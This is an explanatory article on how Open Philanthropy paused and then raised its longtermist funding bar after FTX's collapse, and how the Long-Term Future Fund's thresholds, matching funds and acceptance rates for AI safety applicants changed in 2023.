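Karnofsky announced the pause on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, when he was still writing about the loss of FTX's money as a possibility. He knew that the longtermist bar would rise but not how far, and he told grantees that this could mean "reducing support for a lot of projects, or for relatively few". His staff would hold back most new commitments in all three longtermist areas until they had worked out how far to raise the bar.

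He didn't explain why waiting was better than continuing at the old standard, but the reason is fairly clear. Open Philanthropy keeps its promises to grantees, so a three-year grant approved too generously in November would have tied up money that a better project might need later. For most applicants, a month's delay would do much less harm.

### What could go ahead

| Request | Treatment during the pause |
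|---|---|
| Most new longtermist grants | Had to wait |
| Urgent requests that looked very likely to clear the new bar | Could go ahead, especially if small |
| Money Open Philanthropy had already promised | Went ahead as planned |
| Money to prevent costly disruption to a core grantee's work | Went ahead |
| Applications to existing open calls | Could still come in, but most had to wait for an evaluation |
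| Global health and wellbeing grants | No immediate change |

The pause had a narrow exception for requests that were both time-sensitive and "highly likely to end up above our bar". Open Philanthropy had not yet set the new bar, so in practice a grantmaker had to believe that a project would clear any plausible one. Small grants had a better chance, presumably because a mistake would cost little.

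Karnofsky also did not say which grantees were "core" or how much disruption counted as costly, so investigators had to judge that for themselves.

For many applicants, the pause was meant only as a delay. Karnofsky expected to ask them to wait about a month and then to fund them within three months. Others faced a real risk of rejection, or of a smaller grant than they would have received before, because the bar was rising. Applicants could not tell at the time which group they were in.

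### Three invented applicants

Suppose an AI policy institute has a grant from Open Philanthropy that runs until the end of December 2022 and has asked for a renewal. The remaining payments on the old grant are safe, but the renewal is a new commitment, so by default it has to wait. If Open Philanthropy considers the institute a core grantee, it can provide enough money to prevent layoffs in January while it decides on the rest. If not, the renewal has to be urgent and clearly strong to go ahead during the pause. If the old grant had run until the summer, the institute could have waited.

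Suppose two researchers want $150,000 to start an AI safety project in the spring. They can apply if one of the open calls fits their work, but probably no one will read their application until the pause ends. The exception for urgent requests is unlikely to help them because their project can start later. A grantmaker who has never heard of them also can't tell whether they are far above the bar without doing the evaluation that the pause has postponed. The exception therefore favoured people Open Philanthropy already knew, though the rules didn't require that.

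The third applicant is a researcher to whom the FTX Future Fund had promised $80,000 but paid only half. Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for grantees affected by the collapse, including those who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or customers. It planned to judge them by the same standard as its other longtermist applicants, while giving some weight to stability and continuity, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. It aimed to reply within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

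The researcher could ask only for help with the funding gap FTX had left. Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* directed anyone with a new proposal to apply elsewhere. But the researcher would probably hear back before the pair with the new project, even if both applications were equally good.

Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, wrote that she had begun making grants in October 2022 and was soon working full-time on "bailout grants" for people the Future Fund had left without money. She did not return to a more normal programme until about late January 2023. For most of 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused primarily on technical AI safety, although Zabel's team also funded some of that work. A new technical project may therefore have had to wait about a month after the pause ended before she had time for it.

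Applicants who looked elsewhere could also run into delays. EA Funds, a group of funds that makes grants from donations, was an obvious alternative. In December 2022 its head responded to a public question, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* (2022), and said that EA Funds was still deciding on applications and paying grants, but more slowly than usual. Large payments were especially slow. High Impact Engineers, an organisation in the discussion, had a grant approved in September and was still waiting for the money. The head of EA Funds suggested that people who had lost FTX money could try Open Philanthropy's call.

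### About seven weeks, and a late announcement

Karnofsky had hoped for some clarity "in the next month or so". Eight days after he announced the pause, *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* (Karnofsky, 2022) listed new funding standards and a policy for people affected by the collapse among his urgent tasks. He put off his public reflections on FTX partly because he was so busy with these tasks.

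The next public news about the pause came on 30 January 2023, when Karnofsky wrote that it had "stopped applying about a month ago", once grantmakers had enough internal guidance on the new bar. He said that writing about it publicly had taken some additional time. By his account, the pause ended around late December and lasted about seven weeks.

Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had lifted the pause "early in 2023". This may not conflict with Karnofsky's "about a month", which was approximate. The pause could have ended in the first days of January, or Berger may have been thinking of the public notice. Karnofsky's date is probably the better guide to when grantmakers could resume approving ordinary grants, because he had issued the guidance and was writing only weeks afterwards.

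The late notice didn't harm people who had already applied, because their applications were in the queue when evaluations resumed. But anyone waiting for the pause to end before applying could have lost a month. Other donors also had less information to guide their giving. In a reply to Karnofsky's announcement, Rockwell Schwartz had asked for any indication of new funding gaps, since many people would soon be choosing their end-of-year donations. Open Philanthropy didn't describe its new bar publicly until after those donations had been made.

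### Should Open Philanthropy have replaced FTX's money?

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy should have been spending more during these weeks. Jakob, the commenter who considered the stranded projects unusually attractive, wanted it to act as an "insurer of last resort" and increase its longtermist spending "quite significantly" for about a year while the projects looked for other funders. Besides valuing the projects' work, he worried that a sudden loss of funding might lead the people running them to leave the movement or choose less ambitious projects in future. He also thought that potential founders would take more risks if they saw the community help people through a downturn.

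James Ozden doubted that other funders would appear. Technology stocks had fallen and he expected one or two years of recession or slow growth, so a project below Open Philanthropy's bar might need support for one year to more than three. He preferred exit grants of about three months to give people time to find other work. He conceded that a harsh response might discourage future founders, but he thought a movement devoted to doing the most good should be willing to let its weaker projects close.

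Suppose a project costs $400,000 a year. A three-month exit grant would cost $100,000. Funding the project for a full year would cost $300,000 more and give it nine more months to work and look for another funder. If the work is above the bar, Open Philanthropy should fund it anyway. If it is below the bar, the extra $300,000 makes sense only if the chance of finding a new funder and the benefit of reassuring other founders together make up for the weakness of the work. That chance was probably low for most weak projects because the field's other large funder was gone, so Ozden's proposed exit grant seems better for them.

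The two men disagreed less about the stronger projects. In a later reply, Jakob accepted that the bar should rise somewhat and suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. Open Philanthropy could start with those and check further where necessary. This largely answers Ozden's objection that the Future Fund had chosen its grants by a lower standard, because a ranking of grants is still useful when the bar rises. But Open Philanthropy would have to trust the former staff's judgment.

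Zachary Rudolph argued separately for speed, because employees of an organisation that had lost most of its funding would soon start accepting other jobs and be hard to get back. He proposed a rapid evaluation of such organisations, with emergency money for the most promising. His argument holds even if Ozden is right about the bar, because a good organisation can fall apart while it waits for an answer. Open Philanthropy partly addressed this concern by promising to give priority to urgent and clearly strong applications from FTX grantees.

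Open Philanthropy's response had elements of both proposals. It reported recommending grants totalling $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, which is close to what Ozden had suggested. It also supported some research for much longer. For example, it recommended $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise to data they have not seen in training. That grant also came through the call for FTX grantees.

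### How many people had to wait?

In his two announcements about the pause, Karnofsky did not say how many applications were waiting, how long applicants typically waited or how many urgent requests his staff approved. The normal pace of grantmaking gives a rough idea of the pause's scale. A commenter on Karnofsky's January notice counted 142 longtermist grants, worth about $235 million, in Open Philanthropy's grants database since the beginning of July 2021. That is about eight grants and $13 million a month, or about 13 grants and $21 million in seven weeks.

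The number of people waiting was probably larger, because the database leaves out applications that Open Philanthropy would have rejected anyway. But some grants went ahead under the exceptions. The dollar figure is especially uncertain because the ten largest grants made up more than half of the total, so one large renewal due in December could have changed it a lot.

The results of the call for FTX grantees are only partly public. Five months after the call opened, a commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement asked how many grants it had led to and how much they were worth, but got no answer there. The $753,162 covers only career transitions for individuals, so it excludes the University of Maryland grant and all the money that went to organisations.

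## How was the new bar set, and how high was it?

During the pause, Open Philanthropy's staff worked out a higher bar that investigators could apply to individual grant requests. They had no numerical measure of value to raise, so they ranked their past grants, estimated how much they could afford to spend each year, and decided how far down the ranking the money should reach. In January 2023, Karnofsky called this a "very messy, pragmatic exercise."

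### Ranking 18 months of grants

Each team lead ranked the grants their own team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky then merged the lists into a master ranking, mostly deferring to the team leads but adding some judgments of his own. The master ranking covered nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from that period, plus some grants from funders associated with FTX. If staff had ranked only Open Philanthropy's grants, they would have underestimated the competition for its money.

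The basic rule was that if Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose should rank higher. Rankers relied on rough impact estimates and intuition.

Taken literally, this rule favours large grants too much. Suppose a funder with $10 million can make either one $10 million grant that does 9 units of good per dollar, or ten $1 million grants that each do 10 units per dollar. If it could make only one of the 11 grants, it would choose the large one, which does 90 million units of good, while each small one does 10 million. But the ten small grants together do 100 million. Karnofsky at first defended a limited preference for large grants, then corrected his post to say that impact per dollar was the better criterion. He suspected that the rankers had mostly used impact per dollar anyway, because their instructions were vague.

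Merging the lists was harder, because ranking AI grants against each other doesn't establish whether the third-best of them beats the best biosecurity grant. If the AI team ranks three grants and the biosecurity team ranks two, there are ten ways to combine the lists without changing either team's order. Rough impact estimates help, but they depend on how likely each kind of catastrophe is, and people disagree widely about that.

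For some grants, staff separately ranked successive portions of the money, which they called tranches. The first $1 million for a project might rank much higher than the next $1 million, because extra funding for the same project usually achieves less. A higher bar could therefore reduce a grant without ending it.

### How much to spend each year

The ranking didn't determine how far down the list to fund. To set a budget, staff estimated the annual spending that would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years.

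Suppose a funder wants to spend the same amount every year for T years, after inflation, and earns a real return of r on the money it hasn't yet spent. To pay out $1 a year from now, it must set aside 1 ÷ (1 + r) dollars today. To pay out $1 in two years, it must set aside 1 ÷ (1 + r)^2, and so on up to year T. These sums add up to (1 − (1 + r)^−T) ÷ r, which is the capital it needs for each dollar of yearly spending. Turning the fraction over gives the share of its initial capital that it can spend each year:

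yearly share = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5 percent real return, the share is about 8 percent for 20 years and 5.5 percent for 50, the two figures Karnofsky gave. A funder that spent 5 percent a year would use only its returns and could continue forever.

The two horizons give fairly similar budgets because funding the distant future takes little money today. At that return, about 9 cents invested now grows to a dollar by year 50. A funder with a 50-year plan needs less than a third of its capital to pay for the last 30 years.

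Staff assumed that longtermist work would eventually receive 30 to 50 percent of Open Philanthropy's money. The table applies that range to an invented total of $10 billion.

| Horizon | Share of initial capital per year | Yearly budget if longtermist work gets 30% | Yearly budget if it gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.0% | $241 million | $401 million |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $164 million | $274 million |
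| Forever | 5.0% | $150 million | $250 million |

Raising the longtermist share from 30 to 50 percent increases the budget by two thirds, while shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by less than half. The budget therefore depended more on the split between the two portfolios, which staff were only beginning to review, than on the horizon. Karnofsky considered the 30 to 50 percent range conservative because longtermist work might receive more than half after the review.

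The bar that staff chose implied spending even less than the 50-year rate. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. The 20-year rate in the example is 8 percent, so the bar implied spending roughly 4 percent, or about $120 million to $200 million a year. With a 5 percent return, a fund spending at that rate would keep growing.

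He wanted this room because he expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the capital over the next few years. The room might not have lasted long, since spending would double in less than two years at the 50 percent annual growth that Berger later estimated for projects above the bar.

For charities like those GiveWell recommends, Open Philanthropy had thought it best to spend 8 to 10 percent of the remaining assets each year, about twice the longtermist rate. The difference fits its forecasts. It expected some of the best opportunities in global health to shrink as child mortality and poverty decline, which is a reason to spend early, while Karnofsky expected more good longtermist projects later.

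### Dividing the list into tiers

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They then worked out how much it would cost to fund everything in tier 2 and better, tier 3 and better, and so on. After considering a few possibilities, they broadly agreed to fund everything in tier 4 and better. Karnofsky admitted the decision involved "a heavy dose of intuition".

Open Philanthropy would also fund tier 5 grants, provided that the investigation did not take a huge amount of time and investigators were wary of implying that support would continue for many years. It might stop funding tier 5 altogether if the supply of good projects kept growing.

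A small invented list shows how the parts fit together.

| Grant | Tier | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety lab, first tranche | 1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Vaccine research | 2 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Project that FTX had funded | 3 | $3 million | $9 million |
| AI safety lab, second tranche | 4 | $2 million | $11 million |
| Student fellowships | 5 | $6 million | $17 million |
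| Conference venue | 6 | $6 million | $23 million |

Suppose the funder can spend about $14 million. Everything in tier 4 and better costs $11 million, but adding all of tier 5 would bring the total to $17 million. So it funds the first four rows and spends the remaining $3 million on half of the fellowships.

This example uses invented dollar amounts that match the percentages Karnofsky published. The funder's own past grants, excluding the FTX project, came to $20 million. Of that, 40 percent was in tier 4 or better and 70 percent was in tier 5 or better. The funder would now repeat $11 million of those grants, or 55 percent.

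To apply the bar, investigators had to compare each new request with grants on the list. "Tier 4 and better" meant at least as good value for money as the weakest grants in tier 4, and Karnofsky assumed that investigators would know some of those grants well enough to make the comparison. This gave staff a workable standard without a number, but applicants who hadn't seen the list couldn't use it. The tiers seem to have remained in use after the exercise, since Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* has an entry for "Grant tiers".

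### What the percentages mean

Karnofsky reported that about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant dollars over the previous 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent for tier 5 or better. His point estimate of 55 percent is halfway between the two, which amounts to assuming that half the money in tier 5 would still be granted. He left the FTX grants out of these figures to make them easier to interpret.

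He added that the other 45 percent were not "bad" grants. They had become weaker choices because other funding had declined and there were more good projects to pay for.

The percentages cover only applications that funders had already accepted, so they are not acceptance rates. Suppose 100 people ask for equal amounts and 20 of them pass the old bar. If 55 percent of those 20 would also pass the new bar, 11 people get grants, and the acceptance rate falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. Karnofsky gave no figures for rejected applications, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy could work out the real rate. He still encouraged people to apply if in doubt, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances.

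He predicted that longtermist spending would stay flat or rise in the coming years, rather than fall by 45 percent, because so many good projects now lacked other funding. Haydn Belfield, a commenter, counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million since July 2021, or about $157 million a year. Fifty-five percent of that is $86 million, so to keep spending flat, Open Philanthropy would have had to find about $70 million a year of other projects that cleared the higher bar, including some that FTX had funded.

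#### Dollars and applicants

Belfield's count also shows why the share of dollars that would have met the new bar is a poor guide to the share of grants that would have. The ten largest grants were worth about $129 million, or 55 percent of the money. If only those ten had met the bar, 55 percent of the dollars would have qualified but only 7 percent of the grants, whereas if only the other 132 had met it, the figures would have been 45 percent and 93 percent.

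The grants ranged from $2,400 to $38.9 million. The largest went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and made up about 17 percent of the money, so its place in the ranking could change the result by more than the 15 points between 40 and 55 percent.

Even the number of grants is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because a single grant could pay for many projects. The ten largest grants included $10 million to a foundation for regranting to biosecurity projects and about $7.1 million for regranting by EA Funds. Rubi Hudson, who was thinking of applying, asked Karnofsky whether the higher bar had affected individuals and organisations equally, but got no answer in the discussion.

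Belfield's list was his own reconstruction, and it omits at least one large grant, the roughly $23.2 million that Open Philanthropy committed to the house Wytham Abbey in November 2021. If staff included that money in their ranking, it made up roughly 9 percent of the total. Berger later wrote that the grant would have fallen below the new bar, so it may account for about a fifth of the 45 percent that no longer qualified.

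#### Better than average?

Belfield suggested that, very roughly, a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months. That is close if "average" means the median dollar, because 55 percent of past dollars were above the bar, so a project had to beat the weakest 45 percent. If Open Philanthropy would fund a project only in tier 4 or better, perhaps because it would take a long time to investigate, the project had to beat the weakest 60 percent.

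Zabel estimated a tenfold gap between her team's best and worst grantmaking, which suggests that a few excellent grants pull the mean well above the median. If so, a project could be worse than the mean and still clear the bar comfortably.

#### Grantees below the new bar

A low tier did not cancel a grant Open Philanthropy had already promised, but it made renewal less likely. Rockwell Schwartz asked whether to expect a wave of projects losing their funding. In March 2023 Karnofsky replied that he expected more discontinuations than usual, but he gave no number. He said Open Philanthropy generally tried to end its support in a way that gave organisations time to plan.

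### Had the bar doubled?

When Benjamin Todd asked how much more good a marginal grant now did, Karnofsky had no estimate to give, because the ranking recorded which grants were better but not by how much. Suppose two funders each have four grants of equal size, and each raises its bar so that only the best two still pass. Both have cut the same share of their grants, but the weakest grant that still passes could be slightly better than the old weakest grant at one funder and ten times better at the other.

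| | Good per dollar, from best to worst | Old bar | New bar | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First funder | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 7 | 9 | 1.3 times |
| Second funder | 100, 40, 10, 2 | 2 | 40 | 20 times |

Both would report that 50 percent of their past dollars met the new bar.

Calculating the size of the increase from Karnofsky's percentages requires an assumption about how quickly value falls along the list. With logarithmic returns, keeping 55 percent of the money makes the bar 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times, as high. With square-root returns, it makes the bar about 1.35 times as high.

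| Past dollars that still qualify | Increase in the bar, logarithmic returns | Increase in the bar, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 55% | 1.8 times | 1.35 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

Berger later reasoned that the value of an additional dollar should have more than doubled after FTX's collapse. Only the highest of the six results in the table is consistent with a bar that rose that much. The bar may have doubled, but the published percentages fit a smaller increase at least as well.

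### A bar based on a budget

Karnofsky thought that, in theory, Open Philanthropy could set the bar better by estimating how much each possible grant, including those it might make decades later, would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe per dollar. It would then fund anything better than the least valuable grant it would otherwise ever make. This value-based bar resembles the 50-year ranking that Open Philanthropy had described for global health.

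Open Philanthropy adopted a budget-based bar. Staff chose a standard that gave a reasonable rate of spending, without first estimating how much good the last grant would do. Karnofsky had made and seen several attempts at the value-based method, but none had produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to follow when they differed from his informal judgment. He didn't consider the method hopeless, but he thought doing it well enough would take much more time, which he preferred to use for finding and evaluating grants.

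Jason Schukraft's later account of a new Open Philanthropy team, which compared priorities among catastrophic risks, supports him. The team was producing many back-of-the-envelope calculations, and Schukraft warned that each result depended heavily on its assumptions. Open Philanthropy had no agreed view on how soon transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in disaster.

Ranking grants avoids much of the disagreement within a field. Suppose one grantmaker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 40 percent, and both think a certain grant would remove a ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is. The second will value the grant 20 times as highly. But if they also agree on the proportion of the risk that other AI safety grants would remove, they will rank those grants in the same order. Ranking doesn't help with merging the AI and biosecurity lists, because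 the second grantmaker will place every AI grant higher relative to the biosecurity grants. Schukraft's team was still working on how to compare the two areas.

A more basic weakness of the budget-based method is that it only compares longtermist grants with each other. If every grant turned out to be half as valuable as staff believed, the order of the list and the cost of each tier would stay the same, and so would the bar. The ranking was therefore little help in deciding how to divide money between longtermist work and global health, even though that division determined the longtermist budget. With a value-based bar, staff could see if the money would do more good elsewhere.

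Karnofsky said the budget roughly corresponded to assuming that good projects would grow faster than capital for a few years and then at about the same rate. In the long run, he wanted to be on pace to spend the money within 20 years or so, and he hoped other funders would have arrived by then.

For a decision that had to be made within weeks, the budget-based method was a sensible choice. Applicants were waiting, and a sustainable rate of spending was something staff could estimate. Some people still wanted the numbers. By February 2024 Open Philanthropy had spent $828 million on catastrophic risks (in 2022 dollars) without publishing a detailed quantitative model of those risks, according to a forum question titled *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*

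### Why did so many past grants fall below the bar?

Between 30 and 60 percent of the longtermist dollars from the previous 18 months fell below the new bar, depending on how much of tier 5 Open Philanthropy would still fund. That seems like a lot if Berger was right that longtermist grants vary more in value than global health grants, because a change in the bar should then affect longtermist grants much less.

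This is partly because the bar rose a lot, whereas Berger was comparing the effects of a slight rise or fall. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the bar for a fixed list of projects halves spending. With the flatter returns that Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell's charities, spending would fall by about 84 percent. So the longtermist portfolio could lose 45 percent of its past dollars and still be much less sensitive to the bar than bednets.

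The ranking probably contained an unusually large number of grants that a higher bar would exclude. It covered 18 months in which Open Philanthropy was lowering its bar while expecting billions from FTX, and Zabel's team was experimenting with saying yes by default. When a funder lowers its bar, the grants it adds are close to the new bar, so they are the first to be excluded when the bar rises again.

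The loss in dollars also overstates the loss in value, since the grants that dropped out were those staff considered weakest. If value grows with the square root of spending, the bottom 45 percent of the money produces about 26 percent of the value. The loss could be even smaller under Zabel's tenfold gap between the best and worst grants.

Berger was also extending an argument that Open Philanthropy had first made only about global health, using illustrative figures. Karnofsky's percentages are the closest thing to a test of that argument on longtermist grants. They are compatible with Berger's claim that longtermist spending is less sensitive to the bar, but they also show that raising the bar far enough can rule out about half of that spending.

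### Should Open Philanthropy have published the tiers?

A commenter on Karnofsky's notice, weeatquince, asked for the full list, noting that in global health, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were very specific about where the bar was and which charities met it. The commenter knew the work of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and said its research team found it easier to judge whether a new health charity would get funding than a new biosecurity one. Open Philanthropy's public grants database listed who had received money but gave too little detail to show why. Uncertainty about funding made the team more hesitant to start longtermist organisations and discouraged potential founders.

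Weeatquince also thought the list would help other donors and expose Open Philanthropy's judgments to useful criticism. The commenter had recently criticised the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work, which led some other funders to start looking into the area. That criticism was possible only because the fund published its grants and evaluations.

Another commenter, Aleks_K, worried that the list would create first-class and second-class organisations. Readers would judge a whole organisation by the tier of one grant, without the private information behind the assessment. Grantees would also want explanations, which would take up more staff time. Jason, a third commenter, doubted that the tiers were precise enough to publish, because staff had compiled them quickly and had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2 when both were safely above the bar. He suggested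 treating each tier as accurate only to within one step.

Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would need to contact 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and that many would want to see their tier first and perhaps dispute it. He proposed publishing the list of grants without the tiers. The list would have shown which grants staff had compared, but not where the bar was, which weeatquince most wanted to know.

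Several grantees were willing to have their tiers published. Peter Wildeford volunteered Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, "even if the tier wasn't very good", and Habryka volunteered Lightcone. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide at least 90 percent of the benefit. But a commenter named Linch offered to include any organisation he founded in future "only if the tier is pretty good". If enough people felt that way, the published examples would make the bar look higher than it was.

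Jonas Vollmer, who had first suggested letting grantees opt in, withdrew the idea within a week. He would still have been happy for others to know the tier of his own project, the Atlas Fellowship, but no longer trusted the wider community to interpret the numbers correctly.

The objections to a full public list are fairly strong, especially the risk that people would mistake a hurried judgment about one grant for a verdict on an organisation. They apply much less to telling each grantee its own tier in private, which several commenters suggested. A grantee in tier 6 could have started looking for other funders months before its renewal was due, and one in tier 2 could have stopped worrying. Some grantees would have disputed their tier, which would have taken staff time. As far as Wildeford knew, Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees their tiers. Karnofsky answered three other questions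 in the discussion that March, but not this one.

Descriptions of a few grants near the bottom of tier 4 would have helped new applicants more than the whole ranking, because those grants defined the bar. Open Philanthropy could have left out names and exact amounts, as weeatquince proposed for the full list, though people who knew the field might have guessed some of the grantees.

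## What did the higher bar change for AI safety applicants in 2023?

AI safety applicants faced the higher bar directly if they applied to Open Philanthropy. Many also faced it indirectly through the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made hundreds of small grants a year and received about 40 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy.

### Applying to Open Philanthropy

New projects had to clear the higher bar and compete with projects that had lost their FTX funding. Berger wrote that the call for FTX grantees had produced strong opportunities across the whole portfolio.

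How to apply depended on the kind of work. Zabel's team had open calls for people who wanted to move into the field. Cotra, who handled large grants for technical research, held off on open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Once she had dealt with the FTX grantees, she spent much of her time on renewals and on proposals that existing advisers sent her, so a technical researcher who knew none of those advisers had no open call to apply to. By the end of the year, Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for tests of how well AI agents perform and for research on the effects of large language models.

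Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start a research organisation than for funding the same person's training or doctorate, because new organisations with inexperienced founders had often led to complications. Its senior staff had not had time to develop a clear policy on grants for new organisations, so each one took more of Cotra's time.

### The Long-Term Future Fund raises its own bar

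The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of four funds run by EA Funds, specialised in individuals and early-stage work. It accepted applications at any time and for almost any longtermist project. In August 2023 it reported that it had made 263 grants in the year to March, averaging $34,600. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant in 2022 was about $1.3 million.

Unlike Open Philanthropy, the LTFF had a numerical bar. A fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), estimates that the bar adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

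To show donors what each threshold meant, the fund published fictional grants modelled on real applications. Three of them involve AI safety researchers at different levels:

| Threshold | Cost of funding everything above it for six months | A grant near that level |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than 2.9 | $1 million | Four months' support for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| 2.5 | $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
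| 2.0 | $7.5 million | A year for a computer science PhD, whose earlier grant had produced little, to switch to theoretical work on AI agents ($85,000) |

Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager known online as Linch, described a typical borderline applicant. A recent graduate of a leading university asks for six to twelve months' pay to explore a research idea. A mentor likes the idea, but the fund's managers do not find it compelling. The applicant shows interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Linch thought the median application of this kind was just above the bar before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards. So the higher bar was most likely to exclude newcomers who had not yet had a chance to prove themselves.

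The LTFF would have had to raise its bar even if its income had held steady. It received 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, and their average quality had also improved. Funding the 2023 applications that met the old threshold of 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million every six months. The fund had spent $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, or about $4.5 million every six months. Even with a threshold of 2.5, it would have spent slightly more than before.

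Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, had estimated the new bar from funding gaps and available money across the whole longtermist field. The loss of FTX's money therefore raised the fund's bar at the end of 2022, months before the fund itself began to run out of cash.

### From fixed grants to matched donations

By 3 July 2023 the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly one month's spending. It put on hold the weakest 40 percent of the grants above its bar, which fund managers had already judged worth funding.

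A month later, Caleb Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the LTFF fixed grants. For the next six months it would instead add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. It offered the same terms to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects and had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84 percent of its income in 2022.

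Most of the stated reasons for the separation concerned independence. Bergal worked under Zabel at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF, and Zabel sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. This overlap mattered more after the Future Fund closed, because researchers turned down by Open Philanthropy had fewer other places to apply. Parikh, who ran EA Funds, hoped that separation would bring more varied views to grantmaking and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some of his fund managers had been giving Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he, or even its own evaluator, thought necessary. Bergal was to step down as chair by the end of October.

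In the same announcement, Zabel also wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to guard against its own blind spots while "conserving our support for the projects that seem best to us". Without the match, the money would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. She added that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds.

Matching also changed the effect of donating to the LTFF. Under fixed grants, if the LTFF raised an extra $1 from the public, Open Philanthropy might give it $1 less and spend that money elsewhere. A donor who preferred the LTFF's judgment to Open Philanthropy's would then not have increased the LTFF's budget. With matching, the same donor could give $1 and the LTFF would receive $3, including $2 from Open Philanthropy.

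#### The gap

In a public appeal a few weeks later, Linch (2023) set out how much the LTFF needed for six months:

| | Six months |
|---|---|
| Grants at the ideal rate of $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
| Expected donations from individuals | −$0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | −$1.4 million |
| Shortfall | $4.1 million |

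To close the gap, individuals would have to give another $2 million. Open Philanthropy would match the first $1.05 million with $2.1 million and then reach its matching limit. Parikh had first estimated that about $1.27 million more would be enough, but he had assumed a match of about $4 million, which was above the limit.

Open Philanthropy had not cut its support for the LTFF much, if at all. Its 40 percent share of the fund's income of about $7.4 million in 2022 was roughly $3 million, and it gave about $3.1 million in 2023. Donations from individuals had fallen much further, from about $3.7 million in 2022, half of the fund's income, to $700,000 in six months, a rate of $1.4 million a year. Parikh and Linch partly blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices. Linch also thought that FTX's collapse had left other longtermist organisations competing for the same donors. The LTFF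 had little in reserve because it had paid out more than it received in 2022.

Matching made the shortage harder to manage because the amount Open Philanthropy would give depended on donations that had not yet arrived. Fund managers could not safely promise that money to applicants. They would have known the amount in advance if Open Philanthropy had made a fixed grant.

#### How the shortage eased

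The appeal worked fairly quickly. On 13 September, Linch reported about $1.1 million in donations, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, leaving a gap of $450,000. He no longer considered the fund very short of money for the period, although it could still have used more. By 21 December, donors had used up the match, so they had given at least $1.75 million in less than five months. Parikh had forecast about $700,000 by extrapolating from earlier months, which left out the effect of the appeal.

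The delay still mattered for applicants. Habryka, who was also an LTFF fund manager, wrote that the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many came from people who had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. They needed money to continue their projects and could not easily wait until December.

One commenter on the appeal suggested giving each researcher half the money immediately and the rest when donations recovered. Linch replied that even a 12-month grant was insecure, and that people on three-month grants would spend much of that time looking for jobs, with some leaving for companies or universities. The commenter thought that supporting 14 researchers this way would still be better than supporting 10 in full. Split funding might work for someone with savings who can pause a project, but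 it works badly for a team that has to hire or a student who needs to cover a whole term.

The LTFF's next payout report shows how much harder it had become to get a grant. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, give these figures for the later period, and Bergal and colleagues give the earlier ones:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
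| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, leaving out quick rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Money paid per month | about $760,000 | about $490,000 |

The LTFF's acceptance rate fell further after early 2023 mainly because the fund was short of money. Applicant growth had helped raise the bar by early 2023, but it explains little of the later fall, when the fund decided on about 75 applications a month, close to the average for the earlier period. An increase in hopeless applications cannot explain the fall either, because the acceptance rate dropped by more than half even among applications that received a full evaluation. The fund's bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the following spring.

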